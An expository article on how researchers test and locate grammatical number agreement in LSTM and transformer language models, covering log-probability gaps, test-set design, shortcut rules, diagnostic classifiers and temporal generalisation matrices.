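# Diagnostic classifiers and causal interventions for finding where language models track grammatical agreement

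## Subject-verb agreement as a test of language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. As it processes the text, its internal state consists only of long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations. Researchers have two main tools for finding which activations carry a particular piece of information. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the sentence from the activations of a trained model. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations partway through a run, lets the model continue, and measures how its output changes.

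Both tools work best on a property with a clear label and a measurable effect on what the model writes. Much of this research has therefore used number agreement, the English grammar rule that a present-tense verb is singular or plural to match the head noun of its subject (*the key is*, *the keys are*). Following the rule requires one bit of information, whether the head noun is singular or plural, which the model has to keep somewhere until it reaches the verb.

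The standard example comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*:

> The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural because the head noun, *keys*, is plural. The noun nearest the verb, *cabinet*, is singular. A noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. Attractors cause trouble for people too, both in speaking and in reading.

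The example rules out the rule "agree with the nearest noun". "Agree with the first noun" also fails. In *the bankers knew the officer smiles*, a sentence from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), the verb *smiles* agrees with *officer*. Counting words doesn't help either, because a subject can take any number of modifiers before its verb. The verb's form depends on the structure of the sentence, specifically on which noun heads the verb's subject. Linzen and colleagues built sentences in which changing a single function word changes the answer, even though the nouns and their order stay the same. The next verb agrees with *toys* after *the toys of the boy*, but with *boy* after *the toys that the boy*, because *that* opens a relative clause with its own subject.

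### Comparing two verb forms

The test itself is simple. Researchers feed the model the words before the verb and read off the probabilities of the two verb forms. Write $c$ for the preceding words, $v_+$ for the correct form and $v_-$ for the incorrect one. The model passes the item if

$$P(v_+ \mid c) > P(v_- \mid c).$$

Accuracy is the share of items it passes, and a coin flip would score 50%. Accuracy throws away the distance between the two probabilities, though, so many experiments also report the log-probability gap:

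$$\text{gap}(c) = \log_2 P(v_+ \mid c) - \log_2 P(v_- \mid c).$$

The gap is measured in bits, so a gap of 1 means that the correct form is twice as probable as the incorrect one, a gap of 3 means that it is eight times as probable, and a negative gap is an error. Psycholinguists usually work with surprisal, $-\log_2 P$; the gap is the surprisal of the incorrect form minus that of the correct one.

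Here is a small case with invented probabilities:

| Words before the verb | P(is) | P(are) | Correct form | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.20 | 0.025 | is | 3 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.12 | 0.06 | is | 1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.08 | 0.04 | are | −1 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.01 | 0.16 | are | 4 |

This imaginary model passes three of the four items, so its accuracy is 75%, and its mean gap is 1.75 bits. Splitting the items by whether they contain an attractor is more informative, because the mean gap is 3.5 bits for the two sentences without an attractor and zero for the two with one. If an intervention moved the gap in the third row from −1 to −0.1 bits, accuracy would stay at 75% even though nearly all of the error had gone. Studies of interventions therefore rely on the gap.

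The score depends partly on which verbs are tested. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) imagined a model that gives the correct *are* more probability than *is*, but the incorrect *exists* more than *exist*. The model scores 1.0 if the test uses only *is/are*, and 0.5 if the score is averaged over both verbs. A third method weights the score by probability. If the correct forms together hold 70% of the probability that falls on these four words, the model scores 0.7, because a sample from among them is grammatical 70% of the time. Newman and colleagues computed all three scores for real models with a list of over a thousand verbs. On sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, GPT-2 XL, a large text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.96 by the usual method, 0.76 averaged over all verbs,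 and 0.84 weighted by probability. A high score on *is/are* is therefore evidence that a model inflects common verbs correctly where they are likely to appear, but weaker evidence that it can inflect any verb.

Another choice is how to score verbs that the model splits into pieces. Many models read text in tokens, which may be shorter than words, so *admire* may be one token and *admires* two. The usual practice is to add the tokens' log-probabilities, which gives the log-probability of the whole word. Averaging them instead is meant to avoid penalizing long words, but it can overcorrect. When Michaelov and Arnett (2025) averaged them in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, the two-token singular scored higher than the one-token plural in every condition after early training.

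Marvin and Linzen compared the total probability a model gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a whole sentence. This method can test rules where the error can't be traced to a single word, but the words after the verb add noise to the comparison. For example, in some of their hardest sentences, the model tended to give the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, but its whole-sentence accuracy stayed near chance.

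### Where the test sentences come from

Linzen and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia. For any sentence with a present-tense verb, the answer is the form its writer used, so they could collect about 1.35 million problems without labelling them by hand. They kept 90% for testing, to have enough examples of rare constructions. Using real text guards against a test that reflects only the researcher's idea of a hard sentence.

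In most real sentences, however, the verb's number is easy to predict. As a control, Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still got the verb's number wrong only 4 to 5% of the time. A model can therefore reach 95% overall accuracy without representing sentence structure. So they used an automatic parser to sort the sentences by number of attractors and focused on those with more.

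Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. When they trained it as a language model, its error rate was below 7% overall, but it did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. When they trained an LSTM of the same size (50 units) directly to predict the verb's number, its error rate was 17.6% on sentences with four attractors. They concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network the agreement rule.

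Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues later contradicted that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. Using the same test, they found that LSTM language models do learn the dependency if they have enough capacity. Jia (2019) compared the two sets of results in a post with the same title for a Stanford reading group. The error rate fell from 33% to 3.0% with one attractor, and from 70% to 13.8% with four. The larger model had 350 hidden units and was tuned more carefully.

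A second weakness of Wikipedia sentences is that a model can use their meaning to choose the verb form. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, it can get the verb right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this help in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They took 41 English sentences from a treebank, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical analyses, and made nine nonsense variants of each by replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and number. Grammar still determined the verb form, but meaning no longer gave a clue to it. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*.

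Their LSTM, with two layers of 650 units, scored 81.0% on the originals and 74.1% on the nonsense. The simplest baseline, which always picks whichever verb form is more frequent in the training text, scores 65.9% on the originals but only 42.5% on the nonsense, so the LSTM's lead over it doubles, from 15 points to 32. When Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) reran the LSTM in *Under the Hood*, they got about three points less on each set.

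The English set contains two constructions. In one, an embedded clause separates the subject from its verb. In the other, the agreeing words are two verbs joined by a conjunction, as in the example just quoted. When the words were replaced to make nonsense, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% on the first construction but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% on the second, apparently because some of the original sentences are ambiguous. In *if you have any questions or need*, for example, the last word could be a noun. The overall drop of seven points averages these two changes. The figures imply that about 25 of the 41 originals are subject-verb sentences. With so few originals, a single sentence changes the score by 2.4 points, so gains of a few points from interventions on this set should be interpreted cautiously.

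Templates give the most control. Marvin and Linzen wrote small grammars, such as *the* + subject + verb with a list of words for each slot, and generated every combination, about 350,000 sentence pairs. They avoided nonsense like *the apple laughs* by keeping separate lists for animate and inanimate subjects. The grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one feature, here the number of the verb. On sentences like *the farmer near the parents smiles*, their LSTM scored 57% and human participants 85%.

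Templates produce repetitive sentences. The set has 44,800 sentences with a prepositional phrase, but they all follow one pattern and use only ten animate subject nouns. A model's score can also depend on which words are in the list. In the simplest condition, the LSTM passed every item with *is/are* but only 60% of those with *swims*. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) combines templates with the nonsense method by filling the slots of Marvin and Linzen's structures from a large vocabulary.

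Interventions need another kind of minimal pair, in which only the *subject* changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which still uses Marvin and Linzen's templates, pairs *the song the ministers admire* with *the songs the ministers admire* and sums the probability over about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs. Because the two contexts line up word for word, an experimenter can copy an activation from one to the same position in the other.

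### How a shortcut can pass

A test set is useful only to the extent that it excludes wrong rules for choosing the verb. The table shows the results of some simple rules on the four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and second noun. The last row gives the accuracy of Marvin and Linzen's LSTM on the same four combinations in sentences like *the author that the ministers like laughs*, where the noun inside the relative clause corresponds to *cabinet*.

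| Rule | key … cabinet | key … cabinets | keys … cabinet | keys … cabinets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always singular | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always plural | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Plural if any noun is plural | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Agree with the first noun | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
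| Marvin and Linzen's LSTM | 83% | 51% | 18% | 50% | 50% |

The LSTM averaged 50%, as it would have by guessing, but its errors followed a pattern. It did much better on singular subjects than on plural ones (67% against 34%), and it did better by the same margin when the two nouns matched in number than when they differed. It had a general bias toward singular verbs and was also influenced by the nearer noun.

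The mix of singular and plural items in a test set determines how well a simple rule can score. If every item had the form *the keys to the cabinet*, "always plural" would score 100%. In the Wikipedia corpus, 68% of subjects are singular, so "always singular" would score 68%. Lakretz and colleagues built test sentences with all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns, and these sentences are used throughout the field. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) reports results for each combination separately.

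Balancing singular and plural subjects does not rule out every shortcut. *Does BERT really agree?* balances them, so giving the same answer every time scores only 50%, but the intervening noun always has the opposite number from the subject. Choosing the opposite of the nearest noun's number is therefore always right. A language model is unlikely to have learned this rule from ordinary text, but a diagnostic classifier trained on such sentences could easily learn it.

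"Agree with the first noun" is the hardest shortcut to exclude because it gives the right answer in all four combinations. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, found that it also works on BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of minimal pairs generated from templates. BLiMP has six sets for subject-verb agreement. In four of them the verb directly follows its subject, so a table of word-pair frequencies can often pick the correct form. The other two add a distracting noun, but the subject is still the first noun in the sentence. Passing all six therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned English syntax or only to copy the number of the first noun.

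Including sentences where the subject comes later solves this problem. Marvin and Linzen included sentences like *the bankers knew the officer smiles*, and their LSTM got 99% of them right, so it was not simply matching the verb to the first noun. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) took a more general approach in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. Most of their test suites cross two factors, and a model passes an item only if several predictions about surprisal are all correct. They designed most suites so that a model that sees only five words at a time cannot beat chance.

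### Inside an LSTM and a transformer

The work on agreement concerns two kinds of network. An LSTM passes two vectors from word to word, the hidden activation $h_t$ and the memory cell $c_t$. At word $t$ it takes in a vector $x_t$ that stands for the word and computes three gates, vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
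$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

These are the forget, input and output gates. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are fixed after training, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network also computes a candidate for the new content of the memory, and then updates both vectors, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
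$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The memory equation shows how such a network could keep the grammatical number of *keys*. Suppose one entry of $c_t$ is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. If the forget gate for that entry stays at 1 and the input gate at 0 during *to the cabinet*, the value is unchanged when the network reaches the verb. If the forget gate is 0.9 instead, the value shrinks to 0.73 of its original size over the three words, and if it is 0.5, the value shrinks to 0.125. In a network with two layers, the $h_t$ of the lower layer is the $x_t$ of the upper one.

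To predict the next word, the model multiplies the top layer's $h_t$ by one vector $w$ per vocabulary word, adds a constant $b$, and turns the scores into probabilities. The scaling term that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels in a comparison of two words, so that

$$\ln P(\textit{are} \mid c) - \ln P(\textit{is} \mid c) = (w_{are} - w_{is}) \cdot h_t + b_{are} - b_{is}.$$

This is the log-probability gap, with natural logarithms in place of bits. At the last word before the verb, the choice between *is* and *are* therefore depends on the position of $h_t$ along a single direction. The equations don't require grammatical number to lie along that direction at earlier words.

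A transformer has no memory that travels from word to word. It keeps a vector for every token at once and refines all of them through a stack of layers; the small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at one position is often called the residual stream, because each layer adds its results to it and replaces nothing. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer $l$ computes

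$$r' = r_l + \sum_k \text{head}_k, \qquad r_{l+1} = r' + \text{MLP}(r').$$

The attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At the last word, a head compares that position's query vector with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head that put nearly all its weight on the noun *keys* could carry the noun's grammatical number to the last word in one step. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one activation from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, back to the stream.

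According to Li (2022) in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, the difference that matters for agreement is that an LSTM must carry information forward across every intervening word, while in a transformer the path between two words does not grow with their distance. In both architectures, a hidden state is the vector of activations at one word and one layer. The term can refer to $h_t$ or $c_t$ in an LSTM, and it usually refers to the residual stream in a transformer.

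Transformers also come in two types. Left-to-right models such as GPT-2 predict each word from the words before it. Masked models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, are trained to fill in a blank using the words on both sides. For BERT, the agreement test becomes *the keys to the cabinet [blank] on the table*. Words after the blank can reveal the answer, since *their*, for example, suggests a plural subject. Scores for the two types are therefore not directly comparable, as Jia notes about BERT's error rates of 3 to 4% on sentences with one to four attractors.

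### Attractors in recent models

In October 2025, Michaelov and Arnett studied how transformers learn to pass the test. They used the PolyPythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained from ten different random starting points, with copies saved at many steps of training. For each copy, they computed accuracy separately for sentences without a second noun and for each of the four combinations of singular and plural subjects and attractors, mostly using sentences like *the athletes near the bike know*.

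Average accuracy changed little until about step 256 to 512, then rose. Accuracy in the separate conditions changed much earlier and in opposite directions. At first the models gave *is* more probability than *are* in virtually every sentence. *Is* occurs about 2.1 billion times in their training corpus and *are* about 0.8 billion, so they had learned to prefer the more frequent word. Between steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects on their own or with a second plural noun. It fell steeply for *the key to the cabinets*, which the models had previously got right only because they almost always favoured *is*. They had begun to match the verb to the noun just before it. After that, accuracy rose in all conditions until the end of training.

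The pattern was reversed for other verbs, whose plural is more common because it is also the bare form. For example, *know* occurs 131 million times in the corpus and *knows* 11 million. The models first favoured *know* everywhere, and the attractor then caused errors when a plural subject was followed by a singular second noun. The models went through the same stages later and less sharply for verbs whose singular takes two tokens.

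Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first match the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. They leave open whether the models are still matching frequencies in the last stage or have learned a general rule, and they describe the study as exploratory. It does show that attraction errors arise during training because the model starts to use the preceding noun, and that they shrink as it comes to use more of the context.

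Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven fully trained left-to-right transformers, up to the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. On sentences like *the slogan on the posters was designed*, the verb's surprisal averaged 5.5 bits when it was grammatical and 11.3 bits when it was not. The correct form was on average more than fifty times as probable as the wrong one, so a test of accuracy alone would leave little to study.

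The size of the gap is more informative. It was about 7.2 bits for a singular subject with no attractor, and a plural attractor cut it by 2.3 bits. For plural subjects it was 5.6 bits, and a singular attractor cut it by only about a third of a bit. People show a similar asymmetry. In reading experiments, plural attractors make ungrammatical strings such as *the key to the cabinets were* easier to read, while singular attractors have little reliable effect. Model size made hardly any difference. In relative clauses such as *the marines who the officer wants to promote*, however, the models differed from one another and none reproduced the human pattern. The models are small by present standards. Von der Malsburg and Padó chose that range because earlier work had found that mid-sized models match human reading times best.

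A large gap on a balanced and varied set of sentences is good evidence that the number of *keys* was still available when the model computed its probabilities for the verb, but it doesn't show where that information was stored. In Gulordava's LSTM, $h_t$ and $c_t$ across two layers contain 2,600 values at each word, and the plural could be encoded in one of them, in many, or in different ones from word to word. In a transformer, the hidden states at *to the cabinet* might contain nothing about *keys* if an attention head at the last word retrieves its number directly.

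Linzen and colleagues plotted the activations of all 50 units in their number-predicting LSTM over constructed sentences. One unit tracked the number of *toys* through *of the boy* but switched to the number of *boy* after *that*. Nobody can inspect thousands of units this way, and no single plot would show information spread thinly over many of them. Even a unit that tracks the subject's number perfectly might have no influence on the verb form the model predicts.

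## Training a diagnostic classifier and reading it word by word

A researcher can train a diagnostic classifier on all the units together instead of plotting them one at a time. If the classifier can distinguish singular from plural subjects in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain a pattern that correlates with the subject's number, even if hundreds of units each hold only a small part of it.

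### The procedure

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout, and only the classifier learns. For agreement, the researcher

1. collects sentences with a present-tense verb and notes whether the verb is singular or plural;
2. runs the model on each sentence and stores the hidden state at every word;
3. labels each stored vector with the number of the main verb, so that in *the keys to the cabinet are* every word's vector gets the label "plural";
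4. fits a classifier that predicts the label from the vector;
5. measures the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

A common choice is a logistic classifier. It has one weight for each entry of the hidden state $h$, collected in a vector $w$, plus a constant $b$, and it computes the probability

$$p = P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that also squashes the LSTM's gates into the range from 0 to 1. With $y = 1$ for plural and $y = 0$ for singular, fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

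$$-\sum \left[\, y \ln p + (1-y) \ln (1-p) \,\right]$$

over the training vectors. Confident wrong answers add the most to this sum. To take invented numbers, suppose $h$ has only two entries and fitting gives $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The state $(0.8, -0.3)$ gets a score of $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$, which corresponds to a 69% probability of plural. The state $(-0.6, 0.2)$ gets $-1.5$, or 18%, so the classifier answers "singular". For a layer of 650 units, the classifier has 651 values to learn.

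The linear classifier's prediction depends only on how far the hidden state lies along one direction. The same is true of whether the LSTM gives *is* or *are* the higher probability at the last word before the verb. If a linear classifier can decode grammatical number from the top layer's $h_t$ at that word, the output layer could in principle do so the same way.

When every word is labelled, the first *the* in *the keys to the cabinet are* gets the label "plural" even though the model has not yet reached the noun. Accuracy at that word should therefore be close to the baseline, which makes it a useful check. The baseline is the score for always giving the more common label, and it is 50% only if the sentences are half singular and half plural.

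### A first test on arithmetic

The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, though other groups were training similar classifiers at about the same time. They first used the method on a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with only 15 hidden units. The network read spelled-out sums such as *( ten minus ( five plus three ) )* one symbol at a time and had to give the answer at the end.

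They considered two ways the network might evaluate a nested arithmetic expression. In a recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately and stores the results so far for the unfinished outer brackets. In a cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies require the network to store different values at the same point in the expression. After *three* in *( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )*, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

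Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear model to predict the recursive values from the hidden state and another to predict the cumulative ones. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. However, the decoded cumulative total changed smoothly where the actual total jumps, and the predictions were poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, where the cumulative strategy requires the least memory. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

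They chose linear models so that the classifier would read information out of the state rather than compute it. For the same reason, they were wary of training classifiers on gates. A network uses gate values only after a multiplication and a further nonlinear step, so a linear classifier may not suit them, but a more complex one might infer features that the network never uses.

### Ten classifiers for one language model

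Giulianelli and colleagues applied the method, previously used on toy arithmetic, to the two-layer English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. When they reran the agreement test, the model scored 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones, about three points below the published scores. They got the same results with the script that Gulordava's group had released, and could not explain the difference from the published scores.

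Giulianelli and colleagues drew 1,000 training sentences from the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues, each with exactly five words between subject and verb and at least one word before the subject and after the verb. According to Hupkes (2020), whose doctoral thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* retells the study, only some of the sentences contained attractors. At every word they stored five vectors from each of the two layers: the hidden activation $h_t$, the memory cell $c_t$ and the forget, input and output gates. They trained a separate classifier on each of the ten components. The shortest possible sentence has nine words, so each classifier had at least 9,000 training vectors. Giulianelli and colleagues do not name the type of classifier.

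They then split the test sentences by whether the language model preferred the right verb form. The classifiers were not trained on the model's predictions, so any difference between the two groups comes from the hidden states. The table gives accuracy averaged over all word positions and over sentences with five to seven words between subject and verb and with attractors in various places.

| Component | Layer 1, model right | Layer 1, model wrong | Layer 2, model right | Layer 2, model wrong |
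|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Number is much easier to read in the second layer, and in sentences that the model gets right. Hupkes suggests that the gap between sentences the model gets right and those it gets wrong, which is 25 points or more, is a sign that the classifiers found information the model uses. This is weak evidence, because a confusing sentence could lower the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy for separate reasons.

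Hupkes also finds it somewhat surprising that classifiers trained on the gates do so well. The LSTM equations can explain this, because the network computes every gate partly from the previous hidden activation. If $h_{t-1}$ encodes number, some of that information will reach the gates at word $t$ whether or not the gates use it.

Accuracy varied from word to word, which the averages don't show. It was highest at the subject and the verb, or just after them. The peak at the verb has little to do with memory, because the network has read the verb by then, and *are* is visibly plural. The words between the subject and the verb are more informative. In sentences that the model got right, accuracy in the second layer fell after the subject and then rose again, while in sentences that it got wrong, accuracy did not recover. The two curves diverged at the attractor, and they did not diverge in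 sentences without an attractor.

Accuracy was already above 50% before the subject. Hupkes did not look into this further but suspects that the cause is words like *a*, which can only introduce a singular noun. A test set with unequal numbers of singular and plural subjects would have the same effect. Most subjects in the full corpus are singular, and Giulianelli and colleagues compare their classifiers with a baseline of 50% without reporting how many of their sentences were singular. The test sets were also small, with 50 to 100 sentences in each group where the data allowed. At a single word position, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 sentences and 14 with 50. Sampling error could therefore explain small bumps in the curves, but not the large gap between the groups.

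### The temporal generalisation matrix

Each of these ten classifiers had to use the same direction at every word. If a network stores number differently at *keys* and *cabinet*, such a classifier will do badly at one of them even though the information is present at both. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected something like this, because the LSTM often chose the right verb form even though number was hard to read at the words before the verb.

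*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a test for this, which neuroscientists developed for recordings of brain activity. The experimenter trains a separate classifier at each point in time and tests every classifier at every point. With $T$ points, this gives a $T \times T$ table of accuracies called a temporal generalisation matrix. Its diagonal holds each classifier's accuracy at the point where it was trained.

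To see how to interpret the matrix, suppose that one unit, A, is +1 at a plural subject and −1 at a singular one. The table lists some things that could have happened to the information about grammatical number a few words later, with the resulting accuracies on a balanced set of sentences.

| State a few words later | Trained at the subject, tested later | Trained and tested later |
|---|---|---|
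| Unit A is unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Unit B now holds the number | 50% | 100% |
| Unit A has changed sign | 0% | 100% |
| The number is gone | 50% | 50% |

The off-diagonal scores can be used to distinguish a stable code from one that has moved or reversed, but the diagonal scores, in the last column, cannot. A stable code produces a square block of high accuracies, while a code that keeps changing produces a narrow band along the diagonal. Reversals occur in brains. In one experiment that King and Dehaene review, a classifier was trained to identify an image's position from brain activity when the image appeared. When the image vanished, the classifier was wrong more often than chance, which suggests that the same pattern of activity had returned with the opposite sign.

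Giulianelli and colleagues built the matrix for the memory cell of the LSTM's second layer. They lined up sentences so that the subject was at position 0, a single attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6, as in *keys to the cabinet over there are*. In sentences the model got right, a classifier trained at the subject did poorly at the later words, and one trained at the verb did poorly at the earlier words. Classifiers trained at the five words in between worked well on one another's positions, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The one trained at position 4, just after the attractor, transferred best overall.

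They concluded that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code for the words that follow. The matrix supports a change of code, but it is less clear that the later code is deeper in any sense beyond lasting longer. When the network has just read *keys*, its state holds a lot of information about that particular word. A classifier trained there can use anything that distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones, and much of that information may be gone a word later.

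Every sentence used for this matrix has an attractor, so a classifier trained after it could also get a perfect score by reversing the number of *cabinet*, even if the state contained nothing about *keys*. The high accuracies on the diagonal don't exclude this shortcut, but the rest of the matrix makes it unlikely. A classifier trained at *to* or *the*, before the attractor, had no second noun to reverse, and it still worked at positions 4 and 5. The state therefore seems to retain the subject's own number in correctly processed sentences.

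The diagonal accuracies at the first two positions were already lower for sentences that the model got wrong than for those it got right. No attractor had appeared by then, so the attractor is not the whole cause of these errors. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that an important part of the problem lies in how the network encodes the subject when it first reads it, so they later intervened at the subject. However, the two groups contain different sentences, and the failures may just include more subjects whose number is hard to recognise, such as rare nouns.

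### Moving a classifier between components

The same method works across the network's components. Giulianelli and colleagues fixed the position at word 4, trained a classifier on each of the ten components and tested it on the others. For correctly processed sentences, the second layer's hidden activation gave the highest accuracy (0.92), followed by its memory cell (0.90). A classifier trained on the memory cell scored 0.85 on the hidden activation, and one trained on the hidden activation scored 0.89 on the memory cell. First-layer components did much worse. For sentences the model got wrong, no component in either layer represented the subject's number consistently.

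The similarity between the two second-layer codes is partly to be expected from the equation $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. The output gate $o_t$ is always positive and tanh keeps the sign of its input, so every entry of $h_t$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $c_t$. If a positive value in some entry of the cell goes with plural subjects, a positive value in the same entry of the hidden activation will too. The output gate can shrink an entry almost to zero, though, so transfer was likely but not certain.

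The seventeenth unit of one layer has no special connection to the seventeenth unit of another, so a classifier's failure to transfer between layers is not evidence that they represent number differently in any interesting way. The comparison between layers therefore uses the scores of classifiers that were each trained and tested on the same component.

### Below-chance accuracy after an attractor

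In the failed sentences, accuracy at positions 4 and 5 dropped below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues write that the model's states there "contain no information anymore after the attractor is processed", and Hupkes repeats the statement in the thesis, but it doesn't follow from the result. On a balanced set of sentences, a classifier that receives no information is right half the time. One that reliably does worse must be picking up something related to number, because reversing its answers would give above-chance accuracy.

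Information theory puts a figure on this. If singular and plural are equally common and the classifier is right with probability $a$ on both, each answer carries

$$I(a) = 1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a) \log_2 (1-a)$$

bits about the subject's number. The formula gives the same value for $a$ and $1-a$. An accuracy of 20% is worth 0.28 bits, exactly as much as an accuracy of 80%, and only at 50% is the value zero.

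The obvious explanation is that the attractor's number has replaced the subject's in the state. After *the keys to the cabinet*, the part of the state that the classifier uses to predict the subject's number would then encode "singular". Because an attractor differs in number from the subject, the classifier would be wrong every time this happened. This would also explain why the model goes on to give *is* a higher probability than *are*. The result is also evidence against the classifier having learned to reverse the attractor's number, since that shortcut would have kept working on the failed sentences.

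Accuracy alone can't prove this explanation, because a classifier that no longer detects number may give the same answer every time. If it always answers "singular" and 70% of the failed sentences are plural, it scores 30% without any information about number. King and Dehaene warn of this bias when a classifier is applied to a new time point, and they recommend the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen plural item gets a higher plural score than a randomly chosen singular one. Constant answers give 0.5 whatever the mix of sentences, and a complete reversal gives 0. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used AUC on the same LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They trained a classifier at the subject on all but two of the network's units, and its AUC fell to about zero at the attractor, which shows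 that the reversal is real, at least in their template sentences.

A reversed reading also doesn't show that the subject's number has disappeared. Giulianelli and colleagues trained their classifiers on sentences regardless of whether the model got them right, so the classifiers learned whichever code worked best overall. The model might store the subject's number somewhere else in the sentences it gets wrong. For instance, in template sentences that the model got wrong, Hupkes found two single units that still carried the right number. Training a new classifier only on failed sentences would be a more general test. Those sentences would have to include second nouns that match the subject in number as well as ones that don't, or the classifier could succeed by reading the second noun's number and reversing it.

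### Basque words with the wrong suffix

Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained new classifiers on a network's failures. They worked on Basque, where a verb agrees with its subject, direct object and indirect object. Noun suffixes mark number and case (the noun's role in relation to the verb). In *kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote* ("the cashiers gave the books to the customer"), the ending *-ek* marks a plural subject of a transitive verb, and the form *dizkiote* reflects the number of all three nouns. The ending *-ak* is ambiguous, since it can mark a singular subject of a transitive verb, a plural direct object, or a plural subject of an intransitive verb.

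Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a network to predict the grammatical numbers that a Basque verb agrees with. It got 87.1% right for subjects of transitive verbs, well below the roughly 99% that networks reach on the same kind of task in English. But Basque speakers often leave out the subject, and then the network can only guess its number. So the researchers instead removed the suffixes from the nouns, left the verbs as they were, and trained the network to restore the right suffix on each word.

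This network was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence forwards and backwards, so its hidden state at a noun can contain information about a verb that comes later. It had 150 units and was trained on about 936,000 sentences of Basque Wikipedia. Unlike Gulordava's LSTM, which was a language model, it was trained only to restore suffixes.

Ravfogel and colleagues then ran the network on sentences from a hand-annotated treebank and trained diagnostic classifiers on its hidden states. For words whose suffix the network had restored correctly, the classifiers identified number with 95.0% accuracy and case with 93.5%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 67.3% for number and 61.7% for case. For words whose suffix the network got wrong, new classifiers reached 74.7% for number and 69.7% for case. They concluded that the hidden state largely contains the information needed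 for the right suffix even when the network predicts a wrong one.

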